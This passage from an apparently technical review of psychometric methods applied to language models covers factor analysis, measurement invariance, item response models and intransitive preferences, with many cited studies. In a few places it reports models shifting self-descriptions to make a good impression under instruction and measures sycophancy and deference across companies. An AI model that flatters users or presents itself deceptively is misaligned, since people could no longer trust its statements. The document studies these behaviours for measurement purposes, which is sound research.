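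| Level | $df$ | $\chi^2$ | CFI | Change in CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 70 | 100 | 0.980 | |
| Metric | 79 | 112 | 0.978 | −0.002 |
| Scalar | 88 | 181 | 0.938 | −0.040 |

The analyst can treat the loadings as equal across the two languages, but not the intercepts. It would therefore be valid to compare how the trait relates to other traits in each language, but not the trait's averages.

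### Early tests that stopped at the first step

A multigroup test makes sense only if the factor model fits each group on its own, and early studies of language models did not get that far. Sühr and colleagues gave the BFI-2, a questionnaire with 12 items for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all models from 2023. Each model answered as 100 personas, described in a few short statements about hobbies, diet or work. These are the CFI values when a persona answered all the questions in one conversation, averaged over traits in the first two columns:

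| Respondents | One factor per trait | Three sub-factors per trait | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Humans | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

No model came near 0.95, so Sühr and colleagues did not run the multigroup test. They conclude that the questionnaire is not invariant between humans and these models.

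The fit indices alone are weaker support for this than they seem. With one factor per trait, GPT-4's answers fitted about as well as the human ones. But the human figure for all five traits comes from a different questionnaire, and 100 respondents are few for a model with 60 items, which tends to lower the fit. The large drop in fit for the GPT models with three sub-factors is also odd. Three sub-factors that can correlate freely should fit at least about as well as one factor, because a single factor is the special case in which they correlate perfectly. The drop suggests that the sub-factors were restricted or that the estimation had problems.

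The loadings are better evidence. In human samples, the items for each trait load together on their own component, but Sühr and colleagues did not find this clean pattern in any model. A common reliability check can also mislead. For Llama 2, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the items of a scale correlate with one another, averaged 0.94 even though the one-factor model fitted very badly.

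*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) used larger samples and no personas. It compared 365 British adults with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, varying the sampling temperature between runs. Both the adults and the models completed the HEXACO-60, which measures six personality traits, and a questionnaire about dark traits such as sadistic cruelty.

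The six-factor model fitted the human answers poorly, with a CFI of 0.75. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it produced impossible correlations above 1 between factors, and for GPT-4, the estimation did not converge. GPT-4 Turbo answered several items identically in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. Peereboom and colleagues therefore ruled out a multigroup test. When they estimated the factors from the data without specifying them in advance, the first factor in both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, so it seems to reflect the direction of the wording more than any trait.

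Average scores would have hidden this. In GPT-4's answers, honesty correlated with psychopathy at −0.24, weaker than the −0.57 found in humans but in the expected direction. A researcher who checked only such correlations could have concluded that the questionnaires were valid for GPT-4.

The August 2026 audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė showed that newer models reproduce some human structure, such as the work-performance factors. The match was less convincing for attitudes to change, where mean congruence was 0.770 against a chance level of 0.730 and only 16 models did significantly better than chance. The models also separated related traits poorly. On average, 67% of subscale pairs exceeded a common limit for similarity, compared with 33% in the human data.

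In their audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also attempted the change-in-CFI test against the human sample, but left it out of their scoring because the three-factor models did not converge reliably on the shorter subscales. Their results on congruence and general factors therefore concern configural similarity at most, and don't establish that loadings or intercepts are equal.

### Where the differences between respondents come from

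Factor analysis needs respondents who differ, and it is unclear what should count as a respondent when there is only one model. Repeated runs of the model vary too little to serve as respondents. When Sühr and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without personas, the answers to most items did not vary, even at a temperature of 1.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, ran the BFI-2 100 times on the 2023 version of GPT-4 at a temperature of 1, with earlier answers kept in the conversation. They had to drop 18 of the 60 items because the answers never changed. An item about being inventive loaded 0.25 on open-mindedness, versus 0.60 in a human sample, so the trait accounted for about 6% of the item's variance instead of 36%.

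They take this as a failure of invariance. However, the 100 runs used the same model and prompt, so they differed only through random sampling. An unusual early answer can influence later ones, and a factor analysis of the runs partly describes this influence, which is a poor counterpart to differences between people.

Persona prompts supply the missing variation, but the researcher writes the differences into the prompts. If a prompt describes someone who is shy and avoids parties, a model will probably give low ratings to items about talkativeness and assertiveness. Across many personas ranging from shy to outgoing, the ratings on these items correlate, and factor analysis produces an extraversion factor. This shows that the model has learned how shy people tend to answer.

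Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė reduced this problem by using the profiles of real employees. On the performance and engagement questionnaires, the spread of the median model's answers to an item was still only about half the human spread. Switching a profile between managerial and non-managerial moved the scores by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the difference of 0.46 between real managers and non-managers. Switching the gender moved them by 0.06. A real manager's answers also depend on circumstances that the profile leaves out, while the model has only the profile's 11 facts and its general knowledge.

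Using personas as respondents also hides what they have in common, which matters most for a preference core. As in the sideways table of utilities, the shared part goes into the intercepts, and the factors describe only the differences between personas. A failed factor analysis is therefore compatible with a strong core, and also with a fixed habit of answering.

*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports that models' answers vary considerably when the order of the questions changes. The study tested over two dozen models on two personality questionnaires, with 250 random question orders and, in a separate experiment, 100 paraphrases of each question. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

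Several changes that were expected to make models' answers more consistent did not reliably do so. Step-by-step reasoning generally made the answers more variable, even though the models assigned higher probabilities to the words they produced. Rewriting human-centred items to suit a language model made no significant difference. Keeping earlier questions in the conversation made models under 50 billion parameters less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent.

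Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architectural basis for consistent behaviour. A standard deviation of 0.3 is weak support for such a strong conclusion. A model that answers 4 nine times in ten and 3 otherwise has that standard deviation, and averaging over the items of a scale would usually reduce the variation. The study also includes no factor analysis, so it can't show whether the instability affects single items or whole traits.

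These results are compatible with the lack of variation in other studies, because a model can give nearly identical answers when the questions stay in one order and different answers when the order changes. But shuffling the questions doesn't create a population of respondents, so the variation it causes can't replace the missing differences between respondents in a factor analysis.

### Score shifts between languages

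Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) made the largest set of language comparisons here, in *AIPsychoBench*. They collected 21 psychological scales, with 777 questions in 112 subcategories, and gave them in eight languages to six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A commercial translation service produced the translations, and two researchers checked a sample.

In 43 subcategories, scores in other languages differed from the English ones by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum score. The largest difference was in Arabic, where the models' scores for basing self-worth on God's love rose by 20.2%. In Japanese, scores rose by 9.1% on the emotional dimension of a perfectionism scale and fell by 6.4% on an optimism scale. Russian scores for extraversion rose by 8.2%.

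Xie and colleagues attribute such differences to the cultures reflected in the training text. They may be right, but they didn't test invariance, so the scores can't show that the models have different traits in different languages. The Arabic result could mean that a model is more religious in Arabic, that it answers as it expects an Arabic speaker would, or that the translated items mean something slightly different.

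Isolated translation errors probably don't explain most of the differences. The average subcategory has about seven items, so a single bad translation would have to move its item by 1.75 points on a five-point scale to shift the score by 5%. Stronger or weaker answer labels could move many items at once, but they wouldn't easily explain why Japanese scores rose on one scale and fell on another.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found language effects in newer models too. They gave 30 simulated employees the same questionnaires in Lithuanian and English, and the average ratings of items differed by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between repeated runs. The difference ranged from 0.13 points for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.80 for a version of Grok 4.1 Fast. These are absolute differences, so they don't show whether ratings rose or fell. If all the items for a trait shifted in the same direction,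 the trait itself may have changed, but a mix of rises and falls would suggest that the effect comes from individual items.

Forced choices avoid part of this problem. If a model rates everything higher in one language, the increase cancels out when it has to pick one of two options. This may help explain why Mazeika and colleagues found very similar utilities for GPT-4o in seven languages, although they also used a different kind of content. Forced choices don't correct for a translation that makes one option sound better.

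### The dispute over human tests

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, reject confirmatory factor analysis as a measure of how well models simulate personality, calling its use "both trivial and irrelevant". They consider it unrealistic to expect simulated people to pass invariance tests, because human groups from different cultures often fail them too. They also want to detect gradual improvement, and a test that every current model fails is little use for that.

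They instead give models increasingly detailed personas and compare the resulting personality scores with human data. In particular, they check whether average traits change with age in the simulated population as they do in real ones. They report that the match improves as the personas become more detailed and realistic.

In a position paper, Sühr and colleagues treat invariance as a necessary condition for comparing populations. They compare giving a human personality test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. They ask researchers to define traits on which AI systems actually differ and to build tests for those traits. They leave open whether a model should count as an individual or a population, and what a representative sample of models would be.

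Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are measuring different things. Bai and colleagues study simulated people and explicitly set aside the model's own personality, so human questionnaires are an obvious choice. Sühr and colleagues object mainly to reading the scores as human-like traits of the model itself. One could use a human questionnaire to judge a model's portrayal of a shy accountant and still doubt that it measures anything in the default Assistant.

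Disagreement remains about comparisons of means. Comparing trait levels at each age between simulated and real people requires scalar invariance, which Bai and colleagues decline to test. Comparing only the shape of the age curves requires less, because a constant shift in the intercepts moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. But the items must still have equal loadings in both populations, and their intercepts must not change with age.

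Bai and colleagues have a point about poor fit in human samples. The human CFI values of 0.75 to 0.79 in the earlier studies would also fail the usual limit, so a low value for a model doesn't by itself show that its answers have an inhuman structure. Factor analysis can also show gradual progress, because CFI and congruence are continuous measures, but only if the estimation converges, which it often did not.

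### Comparing one model with itself

Testing for a preference core means comparing contexts of the same model, which doesn't require a human sample. None of the studies described here reports a full multigroup test across the languages or personas of one model. Their evidence consists of poor fit within groups, similarities in structure and shifts in scores.

To test whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in two languages, researchers could give it to the same several hundred personas in both. An ordinary multigroup test would be unsuitable because it assumes the two sets of answers are independent, and here each persona would answer twice. The analyst would need the repeated-measures version, which lets an item's residual (the part of its score that the factors don't explain) in one language correlate with its residual in the other. The questionnaire should include some items where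 agreement indicates more of a trait and some where it indicates less, and the personas should come from a source that doesn't describe them in the questionnaire's own terms.

A test across personas is harder to design, because each group needs many respondents. One villain prompt counts as only one respondent, so the researcher would need hundreds of villains with different histories and hundreds of, say, teachers. If every villain gives the lowest rating to every item about kindness, the ratings of those items don't vary within the group, and the analysis can't estimate the items' loadings.

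## What do item response models add?

Factor analysis treats each answer as a number on a continuous scale, but a language model usually answers "A" or "B", or gives a whole number from 1 to 5. Ratings also have a lower limit, so a model playing a villain can't go any lower if it already gives every statement about kindness the lowest rating. An item response model instead gives the probability of each possible answer, based on the respondent's position on a latent variable and a few properties of the item. These models are best known from educational testing, so their parameters need a new interpretation when the items concern values.

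### The two-parameter model without a correct answer

The two-parameter model is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(a_j(\theta_i - b_j))$$

In an exam, $P_{ij}$ is the probability that respondent $i$ answers item $j$ correctly, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's ability, and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty. The discrimination $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates respondents whose ability is just below $b_j$ from those whose ability is just above it.

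In a questionnaire about tradition, $P_{ij}$ is the probability that respondent $i$ agrees with statement $j$, and $\theta_i$ is how much that respondent values tradition. The location $b_j$ is the value of $\theta$ at which a respondent agrees half the time, so strongly worded statements have a higher $b_j$ than mild ones. The discrimination is how strongly agreement depends on valuing tradition rather than on anything else.

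Suppose the statement "Tradition should come before personal freedom" has $a = 1.5$ and $b = 1$. A respondent at $\theta = 0$ agrees with probability $\sigma(-1.5) = 0.18$, and one at $\theta = 2$ with probability $\sigma(1.5) = 0.82$. If $a$ were 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.38 and 0.62, so the answer would be much weaker evidence about who values tradition.

Without an answer key, the meaning of $\theta$ depends on how the analyst codes the answers. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, fitted two models to answers about 105 political statements. The first predicts whether a language model declines to answer, and the second places the remaining answers between left and right. They call the latent variable "ideological bias" in both, but a higher $\theta$ in the first means more refusals. They found that the standard versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.2-1B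 often avoided taking a position. Both language models are older, but separating refusals from opinions matters for newer ones too, because a refusal coded as a neutral answer would look like a moderate view.

The same formula can describe a preference core. If option $i$ comes first and option $j$ second, the probability of choosing $i$ in context $c$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j \text{ in } c) = \sigma\big(a_c[(g_i - g_j) - b_c]\big)$$

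Contexts replace items, and pairs of options replace respondents. The discrimination $a_c$ is the context's loading on the core, and $b_c$ absorbs any tendency to favour the first or second position. A model used to look for a core has to allow negative values of $a_c$, because a villain persona could reverse the ranking. Models of ability usually require $a_c$ to be positive, which makes sense for exam questions but would push the villain's value close to zero, making the persona look indifferent.

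### Compared with an average score

In the Rasch, or one-parameter, model, all items have the same discrimination, so respondents who agree with the same number of items get the same estimated $\theta$. When everyone answers every item, the model ranks respondents exactly as their average scores do.

The advantage is larger when respondents answer different items. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) points out that item parameters remain comparable in this case because the item response model estimates them together with the respondents' positions. If a language model skips the ten most extreme statements about tradition, its average agreement rises, but its estimated $\theta$ accounts for the remaining statements being easier to agree with. This correction assumes that whether the language model skips a statement is unrelated to how it would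 have answered, which is doubtful if it skips precisely the statements it would reject.

Item response models also handle the ends of a rating scale better. The graded response model gives the probability of a rating of at least $k$ as

$$P(Y_{ij} \geq k) = \sigma(a_j\theta_i - \kappa_{jk})$$

where $\kappa_{jk}$ is the threshold for reaching that rating. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced. Take a four-point item with $a = 1.5$ and thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The expected rating rises by 1.26 points as $\theta$ goes from 0 to 2, but by only 0.23 as it goes from 2 to 4, because there is little room left at the top. An average rating would make the second change look small, although $\theta$ moved just as far.

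### Forced choices between traits

In a forced-choice questionnaire, respondents choose which of two statements is more accurate, and the statements often concern different traits. If a trait scores a point each time its statement is chosen, every respondent to a 30-pair questionnaire has 30 points to divide among the traits, so nobody can score high on all of them. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They describe a respondent's traits relative to each other and can't be used to compare respondents.

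Thurstonian item response models address this by giving each statement a utility that depends on the respondent's traits. In the graded version that Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, use, the utility of statement $j$ is $\mu_{ij} = a_j\theta_{i,t(j)}$, where $t(j)$ is the trait it measures. Respondents compare the statement on the left, $L$, with the one on the right, $R$, on a seven-point scale:

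$$P(Y_{ip} \geq k) = \sigma\left(\frac{\mu_{iR} - \mu_{iL}}{\sqrt{2}} - \kappa_{pk}\right)$$

Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian model gives every outcome its own utility, whereas an item response model has to account for the utilities of all the statements with a few traits.

The item response model can recover a respondent's overall level on several traits only if the answers to some pairs depend on that level. Suppose both statements in a pair indicate a high level of their traits and have equal discriminations. If both traits rise by 1, both utilities rise equally and the answer doesn't change. If one statement instead indicates a low level of its trait, the same rise moves the utilities in opposite directions, so the pair carries information about the overall level.

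### Statements matched for desirability

Okada and colleagues tested whether forced choices keep models from describing themselves too favourably. They started with 98 statements from a public inventory of the Big Five personality traits. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated every statement 30 times, from 1 to 9, on how desirable it would be for an adult. The two models' average ratings correlated at 0.993. On a separate sample of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings.

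An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs of statements about different traits to minimise the largest difference in desirability within any pair. The largest difference was 0.18, and the average was 0.03. For example, "Respect others" is paired with "Remain calm under pressure", and both are rated 9.00.

The researchers tested nine models, three each from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played the same 50 personas. The researchers drew each persona's intended levels on the five traits at random and described them with adjectives. Each persona rated the 60 statements separately and compared them in the 30 pairs. It did both tasks twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression.

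Nine models and five traits give 45 possible shifts between the two instructions. All 45 were in the desirable direction and significant at the 1% level with separate ratings, but only four were significant with matched pairs, though some models still had shifts large enough to matter. The size of a shift is its mean divided by its standard deviation across personas, so a small change that is nearly the same for every persona can count as very large.

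The matched pairs often recovered the intended profiles less accurately than the ratings did. Okada and colleagues call a correlation between intended and estimated traits acceptable if it is at least 0.50 and strong if it is at least 0.70. Most results with matched pairs reached at least 0.50. They note that the test is somewhat unfair to the matched pairs, because each persona gave 60 ratings but judged only 30 pairs.

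More comparisons would probably not remove this drawback entirely, because part of it comes from the matching. Every pair in the final questionnaire combines two statements from the desirable ends of their traits or two from the undesirable ends. If the two statements in each pair have equal discriminations, a persona that becomes more agreeable, conscientious, outgoing, open and calm, all by the same amount, will not change any of its answers. The questionnaire can therefore barely detect a general move towards being a "good person", whether faked or genuine.

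The same limitation affects the intended profiles. The researchers sampled them using the correlations found in humans, which imply that about 45% of the variation is in this general level of desirability. If the pairs gave no information about that level, the correlation between intended and estimated traits could not exceed about 0.74, even with unlimited data. Unequal discriminations would raise this limit somewhat.

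A small shift with matched pairs is thus weak evidence that a model is answering more honestly. But matching does prevent a model from simply choosing the more approved statement every time. The pairs of outcomes used to estimate utilities aren't matched this way, so forced choice alone doesn't protect those studies from a response style that favours socially approved options.

### Statements that are too extreme in either direction

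All the models so far assume that agreement with a statement either always rises or always falls as $\theta$ increases. This may not hold for "People should give a tenth of their income to charity", which a selfish persona would reject as too much and a saintly one as too little. In an ideal-point model, agreement is highest when the statement matches the respondent's position, and it falls as the respondent's position moves away in either direction.

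The best-known example is the generalized graded unfolding model, which *pumBayes* (2025) traces to Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin's work in 2000. For a statement with only two possible answers, write $\delta = \theta - b$ for the distance between respondent and statement. The probability of agreeing is then

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{w(e^{a\delta} + e^{2a\delta})}{w(e^{a\delta} + e^{2a\delta}) + 1 + e^{3a\delta}}$$

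where $w$ sets the height of the peak. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) interprets the sums of two terms as two mechanisms, one on each side of the ideal point. In the denominator, the 1 dominates when the respondent is far below the statement, and $e^{3a\delta}$ dominates when the respondent is far above it. With $a = 1.5$ and $w = 4.48$, a respondent at $\theta = b$ agrees with probability 0.82. Two units away on either side, the probability is 0.19.

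Using the wrong type of model can put respondents in the wrong order. *pumBayes* gives the example of legislators at opposite extremes who vote the same way for different reasons. A model without ideal points can mistake them for centrists. A selfish and a saintly persona could likewise look similar because both reject moderate statements.

But ideal-point models can have trouble with negatively worded items. If the statement became "A tenth is the wrong amount to give", respondents at both extremes would agree strongly. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026) shows that the generalized graded unfolding model can't represent this pattern, so its results depend heavily on whether items are worded positively or negatively.

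### The same position, different answers

An item has differential item functioning when respondents with the same $\theta$ answer it differently depending on the language or persona. Suppose translating the statement about tradition makes it sound stronger and raises its $b$ from 1 to 2. A respondent at $\theta = 1$ would then agree with probability 0.18 instead of 0.50.

To detect this, the analyst has to put both languages on one scale. The zero and unit of $\theta$ are arbitrary, so fitting each language separately gives two scales that aren't comparable. Anchor items, which the analyst assumes work the same way in both languages, provide the link. In this invented example, the average $\theta$ is set to zero in each language, and the first three items are anchors:

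| Item | $b$ in English | $b$ in Korean | Difference | After linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (anchor) | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 (anchor) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 (anchor) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The analyst attributes the shared difference of 0.5 to the respondents, who value tradition less in Korean, and the remaining 1.2 to the wording of item 4.

Like the scalar test, anchor items can't reveal a translation problem that affects every item equally. If every Korean statement were stronger by 0.5, the anchors would look exactly the same, because

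$$\theta - (b + 0.5) = (\theta - 0.5) - b$$

Assuming that the model's values stay the same across languages would attribute every difference to translation, but it would also presuppose the stability that the study is supposed to test. Distinguishing translation effects from real changes in values requires outside evidence, such as bilingual speakers' ratings of the translations.

Comparing personas avoids the translation problem because the items' wording stays the same, but an instruction can still change how answers to an item relate to the trait it measures. Okada and colleagues use the same item parameters for both instructions, so any change in the answers appears in their model as a change in traits.

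### Do item parameters survive translation?

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this with ability items, which have correct answers. They gave 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages to 102 open models. They also gave 400 multiple-choice questions from six subject areas in seven languages to 103 models. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

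With a one-parameter model, item difficulty correlated between languages at about 0.50 for the mathematics problems and 0.52 for the multiple-choice questions. Item discrimination, estimated with the two-parameter model, correlated at only about 0.10 in both tests.

Estimation error explains little of the low correlation in item discrimination between languages. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and estimated discrimination separately in each, the two sets of estimates for the same language correlated at 0.61. This implies a reliability of about 0.76 for the full sample, and correcting for unreliability would raise the correlation between languages only to about 0.14. An item that separates respondents well in English may therefore do so poorly in Swahili. Weighting answers by English discriminations could then give a less accurate estimate of $\theta$ than a simple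 average would.

They also looked for differential item functioning relative to English, using the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors. Among the rest, 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the multiple-choice questions shifted significantly. If none of the 63 mathematics anchors shifted, the share for all the mathematics problems is about 36%. Choosing anchors because they look stable in the same data is somewhat circular, though the method requires some anchors.

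It is hard to predict from this study how questions about values would behave. Science questions kept their order of difficulty across languages better than other subjects did, which suggests that culturally loaded items translate less well. But the item-level test found the most shifts in science, technology and mathematics (45.1%) and the fewest in the humanities (23.5%). The study does show that a translated item may not keep its parameters, even when it has an objectively correct answer.

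### Few respondents, many of them related

Human tests often have thousands of respondents, but there are far fewer language models to test. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) explain in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that the precision of item parameters depends mainly on the number of distinct models. Testing the same model again may reduce noise but doesn't add a respondent. They also warn that related models can violate the independence assumption behind the standard errors.

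Wachter and colleagues followed a rule that calls for at least five responses per test item. They collected 105 responses from each of six models and counted them as a sample of 630. Four of the six were versions of the other two that the researchers had trained to be liberal or conservative. If responses from the same model correlate at $\rho$, then $N$ responses in groups of $m$ are worth roughly

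$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 630 responses are worth about 12.

Analysts can stabilise the estimates with prior distributions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses them because it has many items and few respondents. But when data are scarce, the priors largely determine the result.

### Differences between laboratories

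Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, asks whether models from the same company behave alike. In the abstract of the first version, from February 2026, Bosnjakovic described latent trait estimation on nine models and reported a persistent "lab signal". In the revised version, which covers 18 models from six companies, Bosnjakovic states that the study fits no item response model and doesn't test how many dimensions the answers have.

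Each item is a short scenario with a blank to fill in. The five options lie on a scale, for example from no flattery to a lot. Three decoy blanks are meant to hide what the item measures. Bosnjakovic averaged the scores on 18 such scales.

The revised version reports that the standard deviation of company averages was between 0.84 and 2.09 times the typical standard deviation among models from one company, but it does not estimate the share of variance due to companies. With about three models per company and no company effect, chance would produce a ratio of around 0.6. Companies therefore seem to matter, but so do differences between models from the same company.

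The main result is that five companies ranked in a fairly consistent order across 14 scales where one end is clearly a fault (concordance 0.527, on a range from 0 to 1). Anthropic had the lowest or second-lowest level of the fault on 13 scales, and Meta had the highest on 10. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, accounts for much of Meta's result. The reported p-value of 0.000006 is calculated as if the 14 scales were independent, but five measure sycophancy or deference and two measure false balance.

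Three scales without a right answer, such as attitudes to existing institutions, had a concordance of 0.289, below the 0.33 that random rankings would give on average. Bosnjakovic concludes that companies have no consistent ideological lean, but three scales are too few to rule out a modest pattern. These are all differences between models, so they don't bear directly on whether a single model has a stable core of preferences.

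### One dimension and independent items

The two-parameter model with positive discriminations assumes that a respondent with a higher $\theta$ is more likely to agree with every item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, show how this assumption fails in ability tests. Two models answered 64.97% and 64.85% of 5,761 questions correctly, but one was better at adjective order and the other at logical deduction. Similarly, two personas could have the same overall score for benevolence but agree with different statements about it.

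Luo and colleagues extend the Rasch model by placing models and items on a map:

$$\text{logit}(p_{mi}) = \theta_m + \beta_i - \lVert z_m - w_i \rVert$$

Here $\beta_i$ is how easy item $i$ is, and the last term is the distance between model $m$ and item $i$. A shorter distance means a higher probability of a correct answer.

Items with the same correct answer tended to lie close together. In a navigation task, questions whose correct answer was "Yes" formed a separate group from those whose correct answer was "No". When the researchers removed the estimated effect of the answer category from the scores, two models whose totals differed by only 14 correct answers moved hundreds of places in opposite directions in a ranking of 1,348 models.

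Item response models assume that answers to different items are independent once $\theta$ is known. Statements with similar wording can violate this assumption because the language model's answers to them may depend on the same habit. The item response model will then overestimate how much independent information those answers provide about $\theta$. Asking each question in a new conversation prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones, but it doesn't remove the dependence caused by similar wording.

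### Personas as respondents

Using personas as respondents produces larger samples, but the respondents aren't independent. Okada and colleagues fitted one item response model to all their questionnaires in each format. Nine language models, 50 personas and two instructions gave up to 900 rows, which they treated as separate respondents, although the same persona appears in up to 18 rows and the same language model in up to 100. Okada and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical model with terms for the dependence within personas would be better.

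The item locations $b_j$ include whatever the personas share, as the intercepts do in a factor analysis. They also depend on how strongly each statement is worded, so they can't be read as a ranking of the language model's values. Choices between outcomes avoid this problem when contexts take the place of items, as in the formula with $g_i - g_j$, because the item response model then estimates the shared ranking itself.

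## Is there one ordering, or a mixture of several?

The methods described so far treat a model's choices within one context as a single ordering plus noise. A model might instead switch between several orderings. The fitted utilities would then be averages that might not match any ordering the model uses.

### How orderings can average into a cycle

Elections have the same problem. Suppose one voter ranks A above B above C, a second ranks B above C above A, and a third ranks C above A above B. Each voter is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Chawla and colleagues trace this observation to Ramon Llull in the thirteenth century. Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox.

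Two fixed orderings can't produce such a cycle, because the one the model uses more often wins every comparison. But two are enough if one of them is noisy. Suppose a model always follows the order C, A, B in 40% of its answers. In the other 60% it follows a Bradley–Terry model with utilities of 1.2 for B, 0 for A and −1.2 for C:

| Ordering | Share of answers | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
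| Always C, A, B | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Usually B, A, C | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

An analyst who sees only the averages would find that the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Weak and strong transitivity

Let $p_{ij}$ be the rate at which a model picks option $i$ over option $j$. Two conditions apply whenever $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least 0.5. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

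$$p_{ik} \geq 0.5$$

and strong stochastic transitivity requires that

$$p_{ik} \geq \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk})$$

The cycle in the table violates the weak condition, but the strong condition is much easier to violate. If a model follows the order A, B, C in 60% of its answers and C, A, B in the rest, it always picks A over B, and it picks B over C and A over C 60% of the time. Its majority choices still form an ordering, but it violates the strong condition, which requires it to pick A over C every time.

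Bradley–Terry satisfies both conditions. The utility gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so it is at least as large as either. Any model that adds independent noise from one common distribution to every option's utility also satisfies both conditions.

### A test with the prompt held fixed

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks, each with 50 items. Two tasks, on jokes and runaway-car dilemmas, are subjective, while the other two, on city populations and isotope half-lives, have correct answers. Each model compared every pair of items in both orders under four prompts, with random letters labelling the items. Two of the prompts gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian.

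For each triple of options, the researchers measured how far the choice rates fell short of the strong condition, then averaged these shortfalls. For comparison, they simulated 1,000 data sets from a single ordering. They ranked the options by average win rate and used the best-fitting rising curve to set the chance of picking one option over another from the gap between their win rates alone. The test therefore does not depend on the curve shape that Bradley–Terry assumes.

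They then repeated the test for each of the eight combinations of prompt and presentation order. The shortfall was larger than in the simulations in every combination, and every test was significant at the 5% level, so mixing prompts can't be the whole explanation. The size of the effect varies widely, though. The median excess shortfall was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas but only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is negligible despite being statistically significant.

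Some triples also break the weak condition. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

### The mixture model and its components

To explain these results, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

$$p_{ij} = \sum_{k} \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})\right]$$

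For each answer, the mixture model draws a component $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. With probability $\alpha_k$ it then flips a fair coin, and otherwise it follows that component's utilities $\theta_{ik}$. The researchers included the coin flip because language models sometimes state that they are choosing at random. They allowed up to five components, with a prior that favours using few.

They summarise the result as an effective number of components, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k)$. This number is 1 if a single component has all the weight, and 5 if five components share it equally. Human answers to the moral dilemmas had components with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which is an effective number of about 2.6. These are the numbers for the language models:

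| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
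| Average | 2.82 | 2.36 | 2.02 | 2.31 |

An asterisk marks a fit that didn't converge properly. The highest numbers are close to the cap of five components. In simulations, the method recovered one to three components well but was less accurate with five, especially for components with little weight. A value of 4.89 is therefore better read as "many components" than as an exact count.

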